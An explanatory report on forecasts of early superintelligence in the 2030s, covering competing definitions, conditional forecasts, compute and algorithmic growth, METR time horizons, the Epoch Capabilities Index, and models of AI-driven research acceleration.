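# Forecasts of early superintelligence by the 2030s, and how energy, regulation and slow adoption affect them

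## What "early superintelligence" means and what the forecast assumes

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) far better than the best humans, or than large groups of experts, at virtually all mental tasks. No one has built such a system. Many forecasters expect the first ones by the 2030s, mainly because AI models have become more capable for more than a decade as developers have made them larger and trained them with more computing power. Whether this trend leads to superintelligence by then depends partly on electricity supply and what governments permit. The effects on the rest of the world could come later, because firms and public bodies take time to adopt what laboratories build.

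Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. It is measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. Running more chips for longer gives more FLOP. Researchers also keep finding methods that reach the same performance with fewer operations, which is called a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this gain. If a company doubles its physical compute in a year and better methods halve the operations needed for a given result, its effective compute quadruples. Scaling usually means training larger models on more data with more compute.

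Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the milestone below artificial superintelligence (ASI), is an AI roughly as capable as a typical human at most mental tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, sets the bar at the median human. It adds that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many things, since current models are, though they lack generality. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) uses a much stricter definition, reserving AGI for a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks. An AI could meet the first definition years before the second.

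### Three thresholds

Definitions of superintelligence differ in what they compare the machine with. Genewein and colleagues compare it with organisations. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative model from a small research group that publishes dated forecasts, compares it with the best individuals. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, used the term more loosely at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, saying that the world may be a couple of years away from "early versions of true superintelligence". Headlines tend to drop his qualifiers "On our current trajectory" and "If we are right", which appear in the fuller quotation in ANI's *India's leadership in Sovereign AI great to watch* (2026).

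| Source | Whom the system must outdo | By what margin | The level just below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genewein and colleagues | Large, well-coordinated groups of experts, in virtually all domains | Reliably, and perhaps ten times faster | Human-expert level across a broad set of tasks |
| AI Futures Project | The best humans, at virtually all mental tasks | Twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional | Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which at least matches top experts |
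| Altman | Any executive at running a major company; top scientists at research | Not stated | "Early versions", not defined |

Under the DeepMind definition, from Genewein and colleagues, a superintelligence would reliably beat tens of thousands of experts working together on one problem for ten years, with the technology and textbooks of 2010. The experts are limited to 2010 tools because people with unlimited tools could match any superintelligence by building one and giving it the problem. An AI at human-expert level, but no higher, fails this test. According to the report, such a system would still arguably be a form of superintelligence, and it falls between the two main definitions.

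The AI Futures Project counts an AI as superintelligent when its lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional. If the median professional scores 100 on some scale of skill and the best human alive scores 130, an AI becomes Top-Expert-Dominating at 130 and superintelligent at 190. This definition needs a scale on which such gaps can be compared. Chess ratings provide one, but nothing comparable exists for the work of a lawyer or a chemist. The group itself describes its translation from skill at AI research to general ability as very rough.

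The DeepMind bar will not necessarily be the later of the two to be reached, because Genewein and colleagues count a collective of millions of running copies as one system. Copies of an AI no better than a good human expert, running fast and in huge numbers, might outperform a large organisation even if no single copy came anywhere near 190 on the scale above. The order of the thresholds depends on whether quantity can substitute for quality in this way, which is an open question.

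Altman's remark mixes quality and quantity. His examples, as Outlook Business reported them in 2026, concern quality: a system that would do a better job as head of a major company than any executive, or outperform top scientists. They describe what superintelligence could eventually do, and he did not say how much of this an early version would be able to do. He also claimed that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. That claim concerns quantity, and a vast number of middling systems might satisfy it.

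So "early" has no agreed meaning. The most useful reading is the first systems that surpass top experts at most mental work, which puts early superintelligence just beyond Top-Expert-Dominating AI and well short of DeepMind's definition. Forecasts of superintelligence in DeepMind's stronger sense should give a later date.

The clearest evidence of how much later the harder milestones would come is from forecasters who give odds for several at once, because each forecaster's view of the technology is the same throughout. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's newest forecast, judged in November 2026 that a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that can do all of an AI company's research better than its human staff, was likely to arrive during 2027. It gave only 35–65% odds of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. The milestones are further apart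 in *My AI Opinions* (2026), a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He gives even odds of AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. After that, his median wait is four years for AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, and ten years for AI that could, with its own laboratories and factories, advance technology by a century in a year. Adding medians is crude, but it gives roughly 2034, 2038 and 2044. Any of these could be quoted as his date for "superhuman AI", depending on which milestone the term refers to.

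Survey results also depend heavily on definitions. A 2023 survey of AI academics, cited by the AI Futures Project, produced a median date for AGI of either 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. Some of the apparent disagreement between forecasters therefore comes from their using different definitions. At the New Delhi summit, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic described different milestones from Altman's. Hassabis spoke of AGI perhaps within five years, and Amodei spoke of a "country of geniuses in a data center", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

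### A forecast with conditions

The usual forecast is that early superintelligence could arrive by the 2030s if scaling continues and neither energy nor regulation is a binding constraint, meaning one that actually holds progress back. Some forecasts leave these conditions implicit by extrapolating trends, which assumes that whatever has driven the trends will keep driving them. For example, *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says that extrapolating trends leads to a general-purpose "digital worker", able to do most virtual jobs, by the early 2030s.

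*AI in 2030* (2025), a report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, supports this choice of conditions. It argues that scaling can probably continue to 2030. The most credible reasons it gives for a departure from that path are a change in how society handles AI, such as tight regulation or investors losing confidence; shortages of chips or energy; and a change in how AI is made, such as substantial automation of research, which could speed up progress.

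The first condition, that scaling continues, requires both that compute keeps growing and that the growth keeps producing more capable models. Genewein and colleagues list several ways the second part could fail even with ample electricity and no new laws: good training data could run out, neural networks could turn out to be the wrong approach, new ideas could become harder to find, or nobody might find a reliable way to grade systems that outperform their graders. Because an energy shortage is one way for scaling to stop, the three conditions are not independent, and it would be a mistake to estimate the probability of each separately and multiply the results.

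A conditional forecast differs from a plain prediction by a step of arithmetic that readers often skip. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of early superintelligence by some date if nothing constrains progress, and a 20% chance if energy or regulation does. Suppose also that the chance of such a constraint is even. The overall probability is

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%.

The headline figures of 60% and 40% come from the same beliefs. If a second forecaster agreed completely about the technology but put the chance of a constraint at 80%, the overall figure would fall to 28%. At 10%, it would rise to 56%. Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive can therefore differ by 28 percentage points even when the forecasters disagree only about politics and energy supply.

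"Assuming no slowdown" can refer to the chance of superintelligence by a given date if everyone left AI developers alone, or to the chance after learning that everyone did. The two differ when fast progress itself provokes a reaction. This may happen, since Genewein and colleagues name accidents, misuse and public backlash as possible causes of a deliberate slowdown. Suppose that in 60 of 100 possible futures, the technology would reach superintelligence by the chosen date if left alone, and in the other 40 it would not. Alarmed governments intervene in 45 of the fast futures and 5 of the slow ones. Of the 50 futures without intervention, 15 are fast, so someone who learns only that no slowdown took place should estimate a 30% chance. The chance if developers are left alone is still 60%. Forecasters who write "assuming no slowdown" generally seem to mean the chance if developers are left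 alone, but few say so explicitly.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are among the most detailed in the field, but until August 2026 it was unclear whether they allowed for non-technical slowdowns. Its supplementary materials implied an adjustment for them, while some of its forecasters were making none. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) clarified in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the dates now assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. The group explained that it finds this more informative than trying to guess how likely various degrees of slowdown are. That is a reasonable choice for people who want to inform a decision about whether to slow down. However, the published dates are earlier than the group's unconditional expectations would be, unless it thinks a slowdown impossible.

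Even so, the assumption removes only slowdowns that people choose. The group's model was built to allow for limits on chips, investment and energy, among other things, so its dates do not presuppose unlimited electricity. The forecasting team Sentinel assumes no government slowdowns, self-imposed slowdowns or catastrophes, and on those terms puts superintelligence between 2028 and 2050, with a median of 2039. Because forecasters exclude different things, comparing any two dates requires checking the assumptions behind each.

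Conditional forecasts are also hard to score. If a government halts large training runs in 2028 and no superintelligence has appeared by 2035, a forecast that assumed no slowdown is neither right nor wrong. It is rarely clear how large a slowdown must be to void the forecast; the November update uses the word "substantial" without defining it. Milestones predicted for dates before any constraint slows progress are a fairer test.

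### The date a system exists and the date people use it

A forecast of superintelligence gives a capability date, when some system can do the work. The deployment date, when people widely use the system for that work, comes later, and the deployment lag is the time between the two. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz complains that people often mean different things by "timelines", and he separates the time until a system has a given capability from the time until it affects the physical world.

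Release falls between the two. Anthropic began using its Mythos Preview model internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it on 7 April. Such a delay matters more for an AI that speeds up the building of its successor than for an ordinary product, because work on the successor can be under way before anyone outside has seen the first model. Some definitions include this delay without making it obvious. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires commercial availability, and the institute asked when most of its expert panel would agree that such a system exists. The panel's median, 2050, therefore includes time for release and for recognition.

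Alexander defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that it lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten. His median wait for superhuman AI is four years, so in most of the futures he considers, AI surpasses the top human geniuses before offices have fully adopted human-level AI. These are one writer's rough judgements, but they show that superintelligence by the 2030s is compatible with slow economic change in that decade, and some people expect both. The Core (2026) reported that at the New Delhi summit Amodei, whose company builds frontier models, stressed how slowly businesses were integrating them.

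The two dates mark different points in one causal chain. Power plants and grid connections supply electricity to data centres, where chips turn it into compute. Developers use the compute to train and run models, and more effective compute has so far produced more capable models. Sufficiently capable models take over part of AI research, and then perhaps all of it, which speeds up the next round of models and may carry them past the best human experts. Finally, organisations put the systems to work. An energy shortage affects the start of the chain. Regulation can affect almost any stage, from the permit for a power line to the rules on who may practise medicine. Slow adoption affects the end, so it would seem to delay the effects of superintelligence but not its arrival.

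If businesses adopt AI too slowly to justify the next data centre, the capability itself will also arrive later. Developers pay for chips and power partly with revenue from customers and partly with money from investors who expect future revenue. Genewein and colleagues therefore treat the returns from deployment as one of the things that could keep scaling affordable.

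## How growth in computing power is turned into more capable models

A training run turns compute into a model. Developers begin with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage, called pretraining, they feed it text or other data and it predicts what comes next. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to improve its predictions. In later stages the model attempts tasks, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to good results, a method called reinforcement learning. Genewein and colleagues report that over the last year these later stages have started to use as much compute as pretraining, and even more. Developers can also use compute after training, by letting the finished model work for longer on each problem.

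A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that relates a model's prediction error to its size, its data and its compute. For compute alone it usually has the form

L = L₀ + a × C^(−b),

where L is the average error, C is the compute, L₀ is the error that no amount of compute would remove, and a and b are constants. Suppose b is 0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies the removable part of the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts what remains by another 11%, and a thousandfold increase cuts the original by 29%. Steady improvement therefore needs compute that multiplies year after year.

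Developers can fit a scaling law to small, cheap training runs and use it to forecast the result of an expensive one. The law holds only if they enlarge the model and the training data together. Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model beat larger models trained on too little data for their size. Even then, some simple scaling laws have failed to predict results outside the range that researchers fitted them to.

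### How fast effective compute grows

Genewein and colleagues build their estimate from three rates. Better hardware has raised the compute that a dollar buys by about 1.5 times a year for six decades. Investment in hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the last decade, and algorithmic efficiency about 3 times a year. Each gain multiplies the others, so effective compute grows by

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 times a year,

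which they round down to 10. If the trend lasts until the end of the decade, effective compute will be about a thousand times what it is today. After ten years it will be 10 billion times as large. (The rounding matters more than it seems to: 11.25 multiplied by itself ten times is 32 billion.)

As a check, the hardware and investment rates multiply to 3.75, close to the fourfold yearly growth in the compute that developers have used for the largest training runs. Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves vary much more. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, cites one study that found a doubling every 16 months and another that found a doubling about every nine months. Genewein and colleagues cite, but do not adopt, a newer estimate of sixfold growth a year for recent models. The table uses their figures for hardware and investment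 and changes only the algorithmic rate.

| Algorithmic gain | Per year | Effective compute per year | After three years | After ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubling every 16 months | 1.7× | 6.3× | 250× | 100 million× |
| Doubling every nine months | 2.5× | 9.4× | 840× | 6 billion× |
| Genewein and colleagues, before rounding | 3× | 11.25× | 1,400× | 32 billion× |
| Newer estimate for recent models | 6× | 22.5× | 11,400× | 33 trillion× |

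By 2030, the "thousandfold" increase could be 250-fold or more than 10,000-fold, even if forecasters agree about chips and money. Genewein and colleagues regard their tenfold annual rate as near the low end of published estimates. It is also slower than the growth between 2012 and 2018, when effective compute for the largest experiments rose 7.5 million times, or roughly 14-fold a year, according to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Part of that growth came from rapidly rising spending, which cannot multiply forever. According to the Google DeepMind paper, it was plausible in 2025 that compute, data and efficiency would keep growing at recent rates for another five years. Whether there will be enough electricity for that is a separate question.

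### What a thousandfold increase buys

The safest inference from these growth rates is that today's AI abilities will become very cheap, though this would not by itself add new ones. Genewein and colleagues expect the compute cost of a fixed AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year, even if investment stopped growing. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

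New abilities are harder to forecast because scaling laws forecast a model's prediction error, and no known formula converts that error into the ability to run a research project. If each equal gain in ability requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor, exponential growth in compute produces only linear progress. If ability instead grows in proportion to effective compute, it also grows exponentially. Genewein and colleagues say the true relationship could be either of these or anything in between.

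Small changes in a model's error rate can also have large effects on whether it finishes a task. If a task has ten steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes the task 3% of the time. At 90% per step it completes the task 35% of the time, and at 99% it does so 90% of the time. Someone who looked only at completed tasks would see what seemed to be a sudden new ability, although the model had improved smoothly. Genewein and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that at least some of the abilities that seemed to emerge abruptly in larger models did so because they were scored this way.

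Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency at a fixed level of performance, so a method that matches last year's model with a third of the compute may not improve the newest model as much as tripling its compute would. Multiplying the three growth rates to estimate effective compute assumes that it does.

Recent progress has not closely followed the size of training runs either. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reported that scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% at the start of 2025 to about 25% by October. Developers made the gains on this and similar tests largely without larger training runs, by using reinforcement learning to improve the models' reasoning. A year later, the nonprofit evaluator METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) examined Anthropic's internal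 data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that the company's capability index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and was confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason. METR attributed most of the change to AI's help with the research, though with much uncertainty. These findings are a reason for forecasters to measure capability directly instead of inferring it from compute.

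### METR's time horizon

The best-known direct measure comes from METR, which grades tasks by how long they take people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR pays professionals, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, to complete each task as quickly as they can, and averages the times of the successful attempts. An AI agent attempts the same task six times. METR then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that gives the agent's chance of success for each length of task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is shorter, because agents do better on short tasks.

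A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and agents usually finish them much sooner. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length and doesn't apply to each one. GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

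In March 2025 Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) reported a horizon of about 50 minutes for the best models and a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January with more tasks and found faster growth, with the horizon doubling every 131 days for models since 2023 and every 89 days for those since 2024. The newest figures are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

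If effective compute grew tenfold a year throughout, the horizon grew roughly as the square root of effective compute when it was doubling every seven months, or increasing 3.3-fold a year. With the horizon now doubling every 3.6 months, it would be growing tenfold a year, in direct proportion to effective compute. Starting from a horizon of one week, a thousandfold increase in effective compute would extend it to about 35 working weeks under the older relation and about 1,000 weeks, or twenty years of one person's work, under the newer one. The calculation is crude, since growth in effective compute may itself have sped up, but estimates based on two periods of the same record differ by a factor of almost 30.

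The measurements are also weakest for the most capable models. To find a model's limit, METR needs some tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it was running short of them. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Lee (2026) observed in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could tell at the time whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. In May METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. The January version of the test had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. The November update added much longer tasks, but their lengths are estimates too. The figure of "about a week" is therefore not very reliable, though the upward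 trend has now continued through two changes of task set.

People disagree more about whether the tasks resemble real work. METR's standard tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks involve no other people or agents, seldom limit resources and rarely punish mistakes. Witkin also argues that the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. METR concedes much of this. It says an employee who already knows the project would finish many of the tasks faster than its contractors did, and that agents score substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole.

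These criticisms cast more doubt on the level of the curve than on its slope. If time horizons in real work were always a tenth of METR's figures, they would lag those figures by only one year at a doubling time of 3.6 months. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, at different levels. A forecast would be badly wrong only if the gap between test tasks and real work kept widening.

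### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's measure covers mainly software. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, is broader and combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Any single benchmark is informative for only a few years, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. The index therefore estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and a capability for each model, using the values that best fit all the results. Results from models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one make it possible to place the two on the same scale. Chess ratings compare players who have never met in a similar way, through the opponents they have in common. Genewein and colleagues call the technique benchmark stitching and consider it a sounder basis for extrapolation than a single test.

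An ECI point has no everyday meaning, so analysts translate it into time horizons. The usual rule of thumb, given in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is that about five points correspond to a doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR has measured. A rise of 15 points would then mean tasks eight times as long. But the two measures do not always move together. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview seemed to jump above METR's trend in spring 2026, Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* pointed out that it was close to trend on the ECI. This suggests that some of the jump was specific to software, or was noise.

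An index stitched together from several tests cannot measure anything those tests leave out. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. All six, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, fell short of the standard the group sets for its employees.

### Frontier models in late 2026

AI has gone furthest past ordinary expert level in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by one of its models at once, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The same month, an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a computer-checked Lean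 proof, and Anthropic published a separate refutation. Genewein and colleagues also list other recent results, including a proof about when the equations of fluid flow break down and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

Coding agents have a much less impressive record in everyday research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October they completed 46% of internal tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 35% of the time at launching them.

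Naam argues from these data, and similar figures from Google, that the gap between tests and reality is large and growing. He estimates that the 80% horizon for real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates from the ECI are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. METR had expected familiarity with a project to account for a gap of up to tenfold.

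Applying a rough version of METR's calculation to OpenAI's four success rates supports Naam only in part. A logistic curve through the two March figures gives a 50% success rate on tasks of about 50 minutes, and one through the two October figures gives the same rate on tasks of a little over two hours. At that success rate, task length doubled every five months, which is somewhat slower than METR's trend but still fast. At an 80% success rate, it hardly grew, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. Each curve rests on only two points, and 80% is far outside the range they cover. Still, the pattern makes sense if agents have improved most on long tasks that they used to fail nearly every time, and have become only a little more reliable on short ones.

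Unreliability matters less when answers can be checked quickly. Marcus complains that 50% success is a low bar, and for most office work it is. But a model that finds a valid proof in only 1% of its attempts has a 95% chance of finding at least one in 300 independent attempts, and a computer can discard the failures. The same model is useless where checking an answer takes as long as producing it. This largely explains why AI can settle famous conjectures but struggles to launch a training run.

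The judgement tasks in METR's November update support the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI could be far better than human experts at mathematics and programming for some time before it met even the weaker definitions of superintelligence, which cover virtually all mental tasks.

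### Objections to extrapolating the trend

Even if compute keeps growing, developers could fail to reach superintelligence because they run out of training data. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade, since models have been growing faster than the supply of human writing. Models can generate unlimited text, but training them repeatedly on their own raw output makes them stagnate or get worse.

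The standard reply is that developers can use compute to make better data. A model gives better answers when it spends longer on a problem, or tries it many ways and keeps the best attempt, and its successor can train on those answers. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself. Simulated environments and records of agents at work provide more training data. The reasoning gains of 2025 show that the approach already works for language models. According to Infobae, METR spent weeks inside Anthropic and saw no sign that data, algorithms or compute would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that judgement.

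The argument that models can keep improving by training on their own best attempts is strong for mathematics and code and weaker elsewhere, because it requires a reliable way to judge the attempts. The rules of chess determine who won, and a proof checker can verify a mathematical proof, but nothing comparable exists for choosing a research direction or a legal strategy. Running out of human text probably will not stop progress, but it could make progress more uneven, with the fastest gains in areas where machines can grade the results.

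Another objection is that the current type of model lacks something essential. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that today's standard approach is not enough even for AGI. A model's parameters stay fixed after training, so it does not keep learning on the job as an employee does. Models also still struggle to make robust decisions over long interactions. Some defects may come from the training method itself. The data don't label how uncertain each statement is, which could be one reason models state falsehoods with confidence.

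They reply that developers have been adding the missing parts without starting again. Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, search tools and external memory were all added to the same basic design, and the known defects have become less severe with each generation. Another argument is theoretical. Mathematicians have defined an ideal agent, AIXI, which combines a perfect learner and predictor with a perfect planner and does at least as well as any other agent on average across all computable tasks. Pretraining a huge predictor and then adding planning resembles a limited version of AIXI, so the approach has no obvious theoretical ceiling just above human level. Genewein and colleagues call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive. Because no computer can run AIXI, it gives little indication of how much compute a practical approximation would need.

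Marcus argues that much of the recent progress came from code interpreters, verification and other conventional software added around the models, and therefore does not show that scaling works. Whether the ability sits in the network or in the tools around it doesn't matter to someone asking only whether superintelligence will arrive, but it matters a great deal to someone extrapolating a trend. If the trend depends on a new kind of addition every year or two, more compute will not continue it unless researchers keep finding additions. They have found them so far, and AI systems are now helping them look.

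The most philosophical objection comes from Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of *From AGI to ASI*, who argues that models trained on human writing inherit human concepts and may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. The report's example is a model trained on as much text as a modern one, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. It would have no calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism, and it seems very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity. If he is right, rapidly rising test scores may show mastery of what people already understand, and progress could slow once models reach the limits of that knowledge.

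The October mathematics results count against the strongest version of this claim, because a system that could only recombine accepted ideas would seem unlikely to overturn an assumption that experts had built on for years. But a proof can be new without containing a new basic concept, and mathematics does not require deriving a concept such as force from raw observations. The thought experiment also sets a standard that almost no human meets. People took millennia of joint work to develop the concepts of modern physics, and a typical expert learns them from textbooks, much as a model does.

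Genewein and colleagues reply that large numbers of AI systems could still make up for such a barrier. They also suggest that systems may learn to form concepts by interacting with the world. The systems would then have to test their new concepts by experiment, and experiments in chemistry or biology can't be rushed, so the barrier, if it exists, would slow progress to roughly the pace of laboratory science. It would matter most for the discoveries people associate with a mature superintelligence. Most expert work, in fields such as law, engineering and medicine, applies existing concepts, so the barrier is a weaker reason to doubt that AI could surpass top experts at most of it by the 2030s.

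## How AI that does AI research could shorten the path to superintelligence

Extrapolating the past decade's trends assumes that AI research will continue much as it did when people did nearly all of it. If AI does more of this work, each model helps build its successor, and progress can speed up. Writers call this recursive self-improvement (RSI), a term they apply to anything from programmers with AI assistants to a laboratory with no human researchers. An extreme version is the software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster while the supply of chips and electricity stays fixed.

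The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains why it might not. An improved model is a better researcher, but developing it uses up some of the easier ideas. If the remaining ideas get harder faster than the models get better, progress slows even if AI runs the whole laboratory.

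### The condition for acceleration

Let A be algorithmic efficiency. Suppose that raising A by 1% raises a laboratory's research ability by g%, and also raises the amount of research needed for the next 1% gain by d%. With chips and human staff held constant,

growth rate of A = k × A^(g − d),

where k is a constant. If g is larger than d, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates with no outside help. If d is larger, progress fades. Cunningham and colleagues derive the condition in a more general form, by adding up the strength of every path through which better algorithms lead to further improvements.

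Suppose a laboratory needs 12 months to double A for the first time, and its research ability doubles each time A does. If each doubling takes 1.6 times as much work as the last, it takes 1.6 ÷ 2 = 0.8 times as long: 12 months, then 9.6, then 7.7. Five doublings take about 40 months. If the work grows by a factor of 2.5 instead, each doubling takes 1.25 times as long as the last, and five take about 98 months. The two cases differ only in how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* simulates this kind of loop, holding compute fixed and having AI research labour grow in proportion to software quality.

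The accelerating laboratory completes infinitely many doublings within 60 months only in theory, because in a real laboratory g and d change along the way. Cunningham and colleagues also think it likely that any acceleration would eventually run short of some input. But even a temporary acceleration could take AI from expert level to superintelligence.

In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, ideas have become harder to find, and steady growth has required ever more research. Past estimates for software are similar. Whether AI research is different depends on how much AI adds to it, which Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculate that the loop of AI improving AI research sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes that research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them imply a gain of about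 9% per point since coding agents appeared. As a rule of thumb, five points double the length of task an AI can complete. Research productivity would therefore have to double each time task length does, while the estimate implies that it rises by about half. This estimate is rough, and the gain per point seems to have been increasing recently.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that the kind of improvement also matters. Making an AI cheaper to run supplies more labour for the tasks it can already do, but this soon stops helping if people must still do the other tasks. A thousand extra programmers are of little use to a team that is waiting for someone to decide what to build. Making an AI more capable reduces the share of tasks that only people can do.

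The loop could also be strong but narrow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI might rapidly get better at the skills that improve AI, such as finding more efficient training methods, without getting much better at anything else. It would then score very high on research benchmarks but might never become superintelligent.

### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model forecasts how this loop could unfold in stages. In the first stage, AI takes over coding until it reaches the Automated Coder milestone, when it can replace an AI company's entire coding staff. In the second, AI acquires research taste, the judgement needed to set research directions, choose experiments and learn from the results. This stage ends at the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone, which Lifland and colleagues describe as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers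 than the world's best human researchers and no AI.

In the third stage, AI improves itself without people. The model tracks this stage through Top-Expert-Dominating AI to superintelligence, and its simulations range from a takeoff lasting months to a loop that stalls until more compute arrives. The fastest takeoffs usually involve a "taste-only singularity", in which better research judgement alone makes each doubling of capability quicker than the last. This is the condition g > d again, with judgement as the only source of g. Better coding matters less and less by then, because the laboratory can already program more experiments than it has the chips to run.

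The AI Futures Project says that only some of the model's inputs are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. The most important inputs divide roughly as follows.

| Stage | Measured | Guessed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automating coding | Past time horizons and compute growth; staff surveys on coding speed | How good an AI must be to replace all coders; the shape of the trend up to that point |
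| Automating research judgement | Since October 2026, skill at choosing small experiments | How fast judgement improves in a real laboratory; how much a shortage of experiments slows research |
| Self-improvement | Nothing directly, since no such system exists | How quickly ideas run out; how skill at AI research carries over to other work |

The guesses matter most in the model's later stages. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its creators, does not put much trust in its date for the automation of coding, and he trusts its speed of takeoff less. Eli Lifland, another creator, made his own forecast longer than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages. But he shortened the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence, because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. In December 2025 he gave a 30% chance that this interval would be under one year and a 60%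 chance that it would be under three.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous physicist titotal criticized an earlier version of the model, published in April 2025 with the scenario *AI 2027*. In one of the model's curves, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before, so the horizon reached infinity on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes five months, all the doublings fit within 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 months, whether the horizon today is an hour or a second. titotal objected that the forecasters had little evidence for this shape, and that it made their forecast almost independent of AI's current capabilities. titotal also criticized the formula for how much partly automated research speeds up progress.

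The new model of December 2025 changed the treatment of automated research most. It assumes smaller speed-ups before full automation, which is the main reason the median forecast for full coding automation moved three to five years later. By default, the time horizon still grows at an accelerating rate, on the argument that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must at some point become infinite. Users can choose a steady or slowing trend instead.

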